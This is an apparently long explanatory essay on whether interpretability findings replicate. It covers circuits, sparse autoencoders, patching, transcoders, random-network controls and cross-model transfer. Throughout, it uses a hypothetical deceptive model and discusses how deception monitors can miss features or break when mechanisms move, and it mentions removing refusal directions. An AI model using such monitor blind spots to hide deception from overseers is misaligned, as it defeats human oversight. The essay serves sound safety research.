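Resampling the old prompts degraded the results more than generating new ones did, which is odd because a fresh sample should vary about as much as a resampled one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more stable. But the circuits for Llama on the names task were also much worse under resampling, giving a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% with newly generated data. This suggests that the two tests differed in something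 besides the sampling, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of prompts is a poor explanation, so its instability is unsurprising. The results for the later-year task are more worrying because the circuits disagreed with Llama on only about 21% of prompts, yet any two typically had an overlap of 0.42 or less.

Changing the settings could have an even larger effect. For the instruction-trained Llama on the later-year task, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. They shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, when the maximum for circuits of these sizes is 0.36. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so anyone who checked only how well each circuit imitated the model would have accepted either of them.

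The same data also show some consistency. When the researchers varied many settings at once and collected 330 circuits for GPT-2 small on this task, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. About 40 of these appeared in more than half the circuits, and four in more than 80%. It would be much safer to claim that those four edges matter than that any one of the 330 circuits is the mechanism. The researchers acknowledge that a measure that weights edges by importance might reveal such a stable core.

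They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. No row of the table meets that threshold. Collecting more prompts would help if the instability comes from noise, but not if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. The experiments do not show which explanation is right. They also cover only one family of discovery methods and three simple tasks, although any method that averages noisy scores and then applies a cut-off is likely to have some version of the problem.

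### The score also depends on the test

Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate, or switch off, everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) pointed out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that researchers have to decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what to put in place of the missing activations, and at which tokens to do so. They also have to decide whether to start from the clean prompt or the corrupted one, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of these choices.

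Miller and colleagues tried several combinations on the published circuit for the names task. The original researchers had scored it by the share of the full model's preference for the right name that the circuit retained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit's preference for the right name}}{\text{full model's preference for the right name}} \times 100\%$$

The original researchers had reported a score of 87%, which sounds like a nearly complete explanation. Under other reasonable choices of method, the score rose above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did, or fell below zero, meaning the circuit made the wrong name more likely. The researchers had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which matches the description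 better, the typical score was well over 100%.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging first gives the circuit a score of 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200% on the two prompts, for an average of 125%. The original study averaged first, and dividing first gave substantially higher scores. An average can also hide a circuit that is far too strong on some prompts and far too weak on others, which is roughly what Miller and colleagues found on individual prompts.

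Some of this variation is not error, because different ablations measure different things. The clearest demonstration uses a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program, so its mechanism is known. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges matters only because it carries each token's position. The model fails if a researcher replaces that edge's activations with zeros, which removes the position, but it still works if they substitute activations from another input of the same kind, which keeps it. The edge therefore belongs to the correct circuit only under the first ablation. Three automatic discovery methods had appeared to make mistakes on this model because they used or approximated the second kind of ablation, while the reference circuit was based on the first. Once Miller and colleagues made the ablations match, all three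 methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

So a description of the circuit for a behaviour is incomplete unless it specifies the ablation method, and the same is true of safety evidence that relies on ablation. Anthropic's sketch of a safety case requires that switching off certain features prevents a model organism from misbehaving, and the result could depend on whether the researchers replace the features' activity with zero, an average or values from a harmless conversation.

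### Features that do not come back

SAEs have a similar problem with random seeds. Two training runs that differ only in seed can go equally well and still produce different dictionaries. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that SAE training was robust to a change of seed, based on two seeds, but a direct test has to compare the features themselves.

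In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that set their starting parameters. Because an SAE's features have no fixed order, they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each feature has one vector that detects it in the activations and another that adds it to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as recurring if matching on each vector gave the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, so even recurring features can differ noticeably.

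By this standard, 42% of features recurred in SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia 160M, and 30% recurred in SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Even when nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

The features that failed to recur were harder to interpret on average, but some made good sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in non-English text. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the first feature.

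The share of features that recur depends on the SAE's design and the size of its dictionary. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features recurred, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older design that penalises total feature activity. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this design is more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each token. They also found that overlap decreased as dictionaries grew. If that trend continued, recurrence could be very low in dictionaries with millions of features, like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, but this is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

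Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues reported more encouraging results in a follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models and larger dictionaries and required a feature's encoder and decoder vectors to both match.

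Removing unstable features also did less damage to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, although Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. About 8% of features remained unstable even after ten billion tokens of training. In the older SAE design, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it rebuilt the activations less accurately.

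Many unstable features may be different descriptions of the same thing, just as two people can measure positions on the same tabletop along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE collectively occupied nearly the same region of activation space as those of another, although the individual directions did not match. To test whether this could explain the instability, they generated artificial activations from 100 known features and put 20 of them in a single plane. New SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. The SAEs also found the plane, but the directions they learned within it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

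### Scores for automated explanations

A dictionary with millions of features is too large for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore have one language model write an explanation of each feature from passages that activate it, and another model test whether the explanation predicts when the feature is active. The resulting score is supposed to measure how interpretable the feature is.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature gets a similar score when the procedure is repeated. They used SAEs for Pythia 160M and for Apertus 8B, a larger open model. Their measure of reliability compares how much scores differ between features with how much one feature's score changes between repetitions:

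$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within a feature}}$$

A reliability near 1 means the score mostly reflects the feature, and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. In one common test, the second model reads a passage and predicts whether the feature is active in it. On Pythia, this test's reliability was 0.82 when only the wording of the explanation changed and 0.75 when a different model wrote the explanation. It dropped to 0.18 when the researchers drew a different random set of passages that activate the feature. Even so, this test was the most stable of the four overall. In another test, the second model predicts how active the feature is on each token. Its reliability was indistinguishable from zero when the passages changed.

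Average scores hardly revealed the problem, because increases for some features offset decreases for others. But for three of the four tests, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw of passages overlapped with those from another draw about as much as random picks would, or less. A developer choosing the ten "most interpretable" deception features for a monitor could therefore end up with a different ten with another draw of passages.

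The explanations stayed similar while the scores changed. This suggests that the explanations are more stable than the ranking, but the evidence is limited because automated similarity measures may barely distinguish "text about lying" from "the model is lying". Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with several random draws before relying on a score. They examined one layer of each model and used the same scoring model throughout, so other set-ups could be more or less reliable.

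### The same skill in another layer

All these studies repeated an analysis of a model that stayed the same, whereas retraining a model can move the mechanism itself.

*Start Making Sense(s)* examines how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In Pythia 14M, the smallest model in the series, two attention heads in layer 3 learn to attend from "lamb" to the word before it. Disabling them made the model noticeably worse at separating the two meanings, while disabling other heads in the same layer did less harm.

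The researchers then examined nine more copies of the model, trained on the same data from different random starts. All nine developed similarly, and this kind of attention increased most sharply between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most strongly to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the copies and in layer 4 in the others. A researcher who knew the timing from one copy could predict it in the next, but would have about an even chance of looking in the wrong layer. The researchers did not disable heads in the nine copies, so it is less certain that those heads serve the same function there.

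In the larger Pythia 410M, disabling the six most promising heads had very little effect, and none on the best-performing layer. This model has sixteen times as many heads as the smaller one, and several of them may do the same job. If so, naming any single head as the mechanism could be misleading, even if the model is never retrained.

### When does a different mechanism matter?

How much a different result matters depends on what the developer claims. Suppose the developer of M, the hypothetical model that gives misleading answers, trains it further until it answers honestly on a large and varied set of tests, and publishes a circuit meant to explain the improvement. Another team resamples the prompts and finds a circuit that has an overlap of 0.3 with the published one. The explanation is in doubt, but the claim about M's behaviour rests on the tests and is as strong as before. That claim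 would be weaker only if the developer had used the circuit to argue that M will also be honest in situations the tests did not cover.

A steering result can remain valid in the same way. If subtracting a particular vector makes M mislead users less often, it will still do so after someone trains a second SAE and finds a different vector. The developer can no longer say that the first vector is *the* representation of deception in M, but the safety argument may not depend on that claim.

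Instability is a greater risk for a monitor, but it does not necessarily break it. As long as neither M nor the monitor changes, a feature from a particular SAE means the same as it did during testing, and the developer can test directly whether it detects known lies. These tests do not depend on another seed producing the same feature.

It is less reassuring when the monitor flags nothing, because the search may have missed a relevant feature. Suppose a feature for one kind of deception appears in only 30% of SAE runs. A developer who trains one SAE has a 70% chance of missing it. With five independent runs, the chance of missing it every time falls to 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and with ten it falls to about 3%. Neighbouring features may cover part of the gap, so these figures probably overstate the chance that the monitor as a whole will miss the deception. Still, they are a good reason to search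 more than one SAE. If the unstable features occupy a common region, monitoring that region might also work better than monitoring any single direction in it, but Gerasimov and colleagues did not test this on a safety monitor.

The other danger comes with M's successor. If the developer trains it from scratch, a monitor attached to one attention head could be reading a head that now does something else, while the behaviour it was meant to detect has moved to the next layer. The monitor would raise no alerts, and the model would look honest. Further training of an existing model is a milder change, and the Pythia results do not show how often it moves a mechanism. The safest course is to repeat the whole search on each new version and test the resulting monitor on known lies.

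Finally, some findings concern a single response. Anthropic's researchers, for example, used an attribution graph to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's answer as 491. For one prompt and one fixed comparison, a component's exact effect is a single number, so an auditor has no sample of prompts to vary. The choice of comparison and the approximations in the method can still change the result. An auditor could check such a finding by rebuilding the graph under several reasonable settings and seeing whether the innocent explanation holds under all of them.

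## When a result repeats but its interpretation is wrong

Rerunning an analysis with new prompts or seeds shows how much the result varies, but not whether the researchers have interpreted it correctly, because each rerun repeats any mistake in their reasoning. In a well-known 2009 demonstration, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

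### Findings in untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. A neural network with random parameters is such a system because it has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an older language model. They found patterns in its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this with better than chance accuracy.

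A correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe is a harder case because its accuracy is real. The words of a review contain information about its sentiment, and even random layers presumably pass on enough of it for a probe to use. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network computes the sentiment.

The proposed remedy is to test a finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis, such as "a network with random parameters would give the same result". Researchers choose a score *T*, for instance the probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained model. They then repeat the whole analysis on *B* randomised copies and count how many score at least as high:

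$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised copies with } T \geq T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05, and with 100 copies it is about 0.01.

The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised copies each. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. The researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors with which a model represents each token before any layer processes it) and randomised only the layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance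 in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and by the end of the network the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. The geographic finding therefore survived, but much of the information that had seemed to come from the layers was already in the embeddings.

These results show that comparing a probe's accuracy with guessing cannot separate what the model computes from what is already in the text. A deception probe on M, the hypothetical model from earlier, could likewise succeed because of words such as "pretend" in the prompts. The BERT results do not show that the model fails to represent sentiment. Its advantage over the randomised copies grew in the later layers, and a task that a probe can solve from the words alone leaves little room for the trained model to do better.

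Even when an explanation beats a random network, it may not identify the right mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher switches B off, the output stays correct, so A looks like the complete mechanism. If they switch A off instead, B looks like the complete mechanism. Both explanations get a perfect score however often researchers repeat the test. To show that each is incomplete, a researcher has to force one component to 1 while the input is 0. Forcing A to 1 makes the real output 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that includes only A in the same way. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between competing explanations.

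### Interpretable features without any training

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs can also produce plausible results from untrained networks. They compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with three randomised versions of each. One version had the model's own parameters from before training. The other two had new random parameters with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that its activations had no consistent relation to the text.

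They trained SAEs on all of these, with dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activations and 32 features active per token. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explain them. The same model then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the right ones. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

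For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. The gap between trained and randomised versions was larger in the smallest models. Results were similar for how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations, with the randomised versions generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control.

The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

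$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here *p* is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token *t*. A feature active only on the word "deceive" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models it tended to stay low, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. However, high entropy does not prove abstraction, because the noise control had high entropy too.

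A feature that responds to a single word is easy to explain, so it can score well. Suppose M's developer finds a feature with the label "text about deception" and an excellent score. If the feature is active only on the word "deceive", it would miss any lie that does not contain the word, and an SAE trained on a random network might have found it as well. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have learned something from trained models, not that they learn nothing. Their experiments covered one family of models, and an earlier study of one-layer models found that the scores distinguished trained models from random ones.

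### How patching can take a route the model does not use

Probes and explanation scores are only correlational, while interventions can provide causal evidence. The most common intervention is activation patching, the method described earlier for finding circuits. Researchers copy a component's activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the second run's answer changes to match the first's.

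Researchers who want to locate a concept more precisely can patch a single direction *v* of unit length instead of the whole component. They leave the activations *h* as they are, except for how far they extend along *v*:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Researchers often find the direction *v* with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains *v* until patching it produces the desired answer. The training rewards that answer regardless of how the model computes it.

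Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a tiny network to show what can go wrong. It turns an input *x* into three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore always equals *x*, and the third unit does all the work. The first unit varies with the input, but nothing reads it. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. Now take the direction halfway between the first two units and patch it from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1:

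| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, *x* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, *x* = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patched output is 5, as we would expect if the direction carried the input, and anyone who repeats the experiment will get the same result. But the third unit still has its old value. The patch took the difference between the inputs from a unit that doesn't affect the output and wrote part of it into a unit that is normally inactive.

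Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the earlier task of choosing between "John" and "Mary". They looked for the signal that tells later components which position the repeated name was in. DAS found a direction for it in the MLP of layer 8, although earlier work on the circuit had found no significant contribution from that MLP. Their score was the share of the model's preference for the right name that the patch removed:

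| What the researchers patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later weights can read | 13.5% |
| Only the part that later weights cannot read | 0% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the preference. Leaving out the direction's unreadable part eliminated most of that reduction, although patching that part alone had no effect. The researchers concluded that the patch had activated a dormant pathway, much as in the tiny network.

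The researchers did not conclude that patching always misleads. They patched a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. This removed 140.7% of the preference, reversing it on average. Patching only the readable part of the direction removed 127.5%, and the researchers considered the direction a faithful representation of the signal.

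### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, rejected this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that the MLP direction had changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they had seen success rates of around 85% on another task. They would have called 4.2% a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components may carry the same signal, so one that removes half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

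Wu and colleagues also showed that the test for an illusion can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the tiny network, patching the third unit from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5. Patching only the part of that direction that the output weights act on gives 1.8. This removes 80% of the effect, so the test classifies the direction as an illusion.

This counterexample depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled to unit length. Wu and colleagues left it shorter, but noted that the original code rescales it and expected this to make the problem worse. Patching along the rescaled direction instead gives exactly 5, so the third unit passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because the network's output depends on only one combination of its hidden units, and both directions reduce to that combination. The network illustrates the danger well, but it is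 too simple to show whether the test can detect it.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as the model's own mechanism. Wu and colleagues regard these effects as facts about the geometry of representations, and say that activations will naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their tiny network, where a change of coordinates makes the misleading direction the one the network uses. They reply that in the real model, such a change would have to mix activations from separate components.

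Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if one splits a set of activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the other parts push the output the opposite way. DAS favours such parts because its usual objective rewards ever larger effects. In one small model, the direction DAS found moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect the network itself produces.

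On this account, a larger effect is not stronger evidence that a direction represents a concept. The same applies to the direction in GPT-2's residual stream, which removed 140.7% of the preference, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. Part of its effect may come from the training objective, even if the direction is real.

### Planting a wrong mechanism on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the right mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* addresses this by adding hidden pathways to four existing models, the largest with seven billion parameters. Each added unit has a threshold just above the highest value its input reached on any test prompt, so the pathways stay inactive in normal runs on those prompts and don't change the model's behaviour. When an intervention succeeds, the researchers switch the pathways off. If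 the answer reverts, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

DAS often found the planted pathways. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". For the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to spot, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on the planted units. On a second task, choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of which mechanism produced it.

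The researchers then tested ways to detect wrong-mechanism successes. An obvious idea is that a misleading patch should push the activations far from their natural values. A second approach looks at what happens later in the network. It holds each later unit within the range it occupies in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference is lost. A refinement first moves the later activations towards similar natural ones. The AUROC scores below count only successful interventions and cover both tasks and all four models:

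| Detector | Pathways visible in single units | Pathways visible only in combinations of units |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations at the patched site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding later units within their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving activations towards natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A patch can look normal at the layer where the researcher makes it and still cause abnormal activations in later layers. Testing those later layers works well when single units leave their usual range, but no detector in the study was reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

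This limits what the study can show about unmodified models. In those, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on units outside their natural range. The same measure had detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes with the visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6% with the combined ones. The low figure is therefore good evidence against visible pathways in unmodified models, but almost none against combined ones. When the researchers barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, it rarely succeeded on the verb task, but about 30% of its successes depended on units outside their natural range. Those successes may have relied on the wrong mechanism, but nobody can confirm this without planted pathways.

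In the comparison of graphics processors mentioned earlier, the researchers ran one GPT-2 experiment with the same code on two processors. The success rate of DAS replicated closely, at 98.6% on one and 99.5% on the other, but the share of all successful interventions that worked by the wrong mechanism was 24% on the first processor (246 of 1,024) and 8% on the second (66 of 853). Among successes, the range test score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. This comparison covered a single configuration, while the study's main scores are averages over many.

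### A transcoder that memorises what the model did not

The tools researchers use to describe a mechanism can introduce a false one. A transcoder, which is related to the SAE, takes a layer's input and predicts its output through a small number of active features. Researchers can study these features in place of the layer's own units, but the transcoder may produce the right output by a different calculation from the layer's.

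Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a simple case at Anthropic. The "model" is a single layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With random training data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these two features for each number. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that activated on this input and produced the whole output at once. The transcoder had memorised the input, though the layer itself processes it like any other.

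Training favoured memorising the repeated input because it penalises the number of active features, and the memorised method needs only one feature where the correct method needs three. In Olah's experiments, memorisation depended on the product of how often the input was repeated and how strong the penalty was.

The two calculations give the same answer on the repeated input, so rerunning them on it would never reveal the difference, but changing the input slightly does. Suppose the memorised feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2 (an invented value) and writes the result into all three places of the output. For (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first number rises to 1.1, the real layer gives (1.1, 1, 1), but the feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). Each output depends on all three inputs in the transcoder, but only on the input in the same position in the real layer.

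When Olah penalised such differences during training, the memorised feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary and asks readers to place little confidence in it. It also does not show how often this problem occurs in large language models. Still, an attribution graph that relies on transcoders could contain a false step of this kind even if it predicts the model's output well.

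### The control that would have exposed each error

In each of these cases, one further comparison would have revealed the problem:

| Mistaken conclusion | Control | Result that exposes the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The model computes a concept because a probe can read it | The same probe on randomised copies | The copies score about as well |
| An SAE has found learned concepts because its features are easy to explain | An SAE trained on a randomised model | Its features score about as well |
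| One component is the whole mechanism because it is sufficient | Forcing each of the other components to a new value | The output changes when the explanation says it should not |
| A direction carries a signal because patching it changes the answer | Patching the whole component, and holding later units within their natural ranges | The whole has less effect than the part, or the effect disappears |
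| A transcoder's features show how a layer works because its outputs match | The same small change to the input of both | The outputs diverge |

Most of these are cheap. None requires retraining the original model, although the second requires training another SAE.

But each control tests only one alternative explanation. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, patching the whole hidden layer gives 5, the same as patching the misleading direction, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. M's supposed deception direction could pass every test in the table and still represent role-play, as in the earlier example, because the mechanism would be real and only its label wrong.

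## What a failed replication on another model shows

Outside researchers can rarely examine the activations of a commercial model, so they usually repeat its developer's studies on an open one. If the finding does not appear there, it may be wrong, it may be true of the first model but not the second, or the second team may have searched the wrong layer. The failure is strong evidence against the finding only if a true finding would probably have replicated on the second model.

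### The weight of a single failure

Bayes' rule turns that condition into numbers. Let *T* mean that the finding is true and *F* that the replication fails:

$$P(T \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(F \mid T)\,P(T) + P(F \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)}$$

Suppose reviewers are 80% confident that the direction in M, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, represents deception. Another team then looks for such a direction in a second model, N, and does not find one. The reviewers assume that a false finding would replicate 10% of the time by luck, so it would fail 90% of the time. If they expect a true finding to replicate 80% of the time, their confidence falls to 0.47:

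$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.16}{0.34} \approx 0.47$$

If N is so different from M that even a true finding would replicate only half the time, their confidence falls only to 0.69:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.40}{0.58} \approx 0.69$$

| Chance that a true finding replicates | Confidence after a failure | Confidence after a success |
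|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A failed replication quickly becomes weak evidence against the finding as the second model differs more from the original. A successful replication remains informative across larger differences, because success on a very different model is hard to explain unless the finding is true.

The 10% chance that a false finding replicates also matters, and it may be too low. If M's direction really represents role-play and the second team uses the same kind of prompts, the team may well see the same drop in misleading answers in N. If true and false findings both replicated half the time, neither a successful nor a failed replication would be evidence about whether the finding is true.

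All these probabilities are invented. The most important is the chance that a true finding carries over to another model, and several studies provide evidence about it.

### Coffee features in Llama 3.1

Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet using Llama 3.1 8B. They used ready-made SAEs for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. A language model had labelled the features.

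The basic results replicated on Llama. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on words such as "coffee" and "espresso", and also in German and Japanese translations of the same passage. When the researchers wrote sentences at four levels of closeness to coffee, the feature's activity rose with each closer level. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos, but wrote about coffee when they amplified the feature. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved as their labels suggested.

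Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as being about Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens.

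Layer 18 alone had five coffee features with slightly different labels. For each one, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its label and should have activated it strongly. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. One of the five, supposedly about drinks such as wine and coffee, did not activate on the word "coffee" by itself but did activate on "cup of poison".

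Steering was also sensitive to its settings. The researchers tried to make the model name tennis as its favourite sport by amplifying the only tennis feature in layer 16. At a strength of 1, the answer changed from baseball to soccer. At 2, the model wrote about tennis, then moved on to other sports. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text and steering in late layers had little effect, though this impression comes from examples rather than measurement. Anthropic had earlier reported a range of strengths that left a model's test scores intact, but Ronge and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature with no effect would also leave the scores intact.

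These results support Anthropic's claim that large models contain interpretable features that can be used to steer them. They count against the stronger claim that researchers can rely on a feature's label. The researchers acknowledge that a mismatch might come from the feature, its label or the steering. Anthropic's largest dictionary also had about a thousand times as many features as each of these SAEs, so it might have had separate features for coffee and coffins. Anthropic steered by fixing a feature at a multiple of its maximum activation, while Ronge and colleagues describe adding a multiple of its current output, so their steering strengths are not comparable.

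The researchers also say that their examples are not representative, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. They argue that a few easily found faults are enough to cause concern in safety-critical uses. Their argument is reasonable for anyone who plans to use automated labels without checking them. The "coff" feature is almost no evidence about any particular feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, but it shows that automated labelling, which Anthropic also used, can go wrong.

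### Carrying a direction from one model to another

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* comes closer to measuring how well a true finding transfers. Many chat models have a direction for refusal. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. The paper reports attempts to transfer this direction between eleven models, which gave 110 pairs. The models came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters.

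For each pair, the researchers ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. They passed the first model's refusal direction through the map and added the result to the second model's activations. They also carried over a direction that scores candidate answers to multiple-choice questions by how likely they are to be correct. They used this one only to choose between the answers, without changing the second model's activations. They then compared the effect with that of the second model's own direction:

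$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0}$$

*E* is the rate of refusal or correct answers, and the subscript 0 marks the rate without any direction. If a model's own direction raises refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 80%, for example, and the carried one raises them to 40%, recovery is 50%. The results depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map:

| Prompts for fitting the map | Refusal | Correct answers, science questions | Correct answers, common misconceptions |
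|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions from nine fields | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same questions, plus prompts like those the direction acts on | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| No map, random direction | 1% | −150% | −6% |

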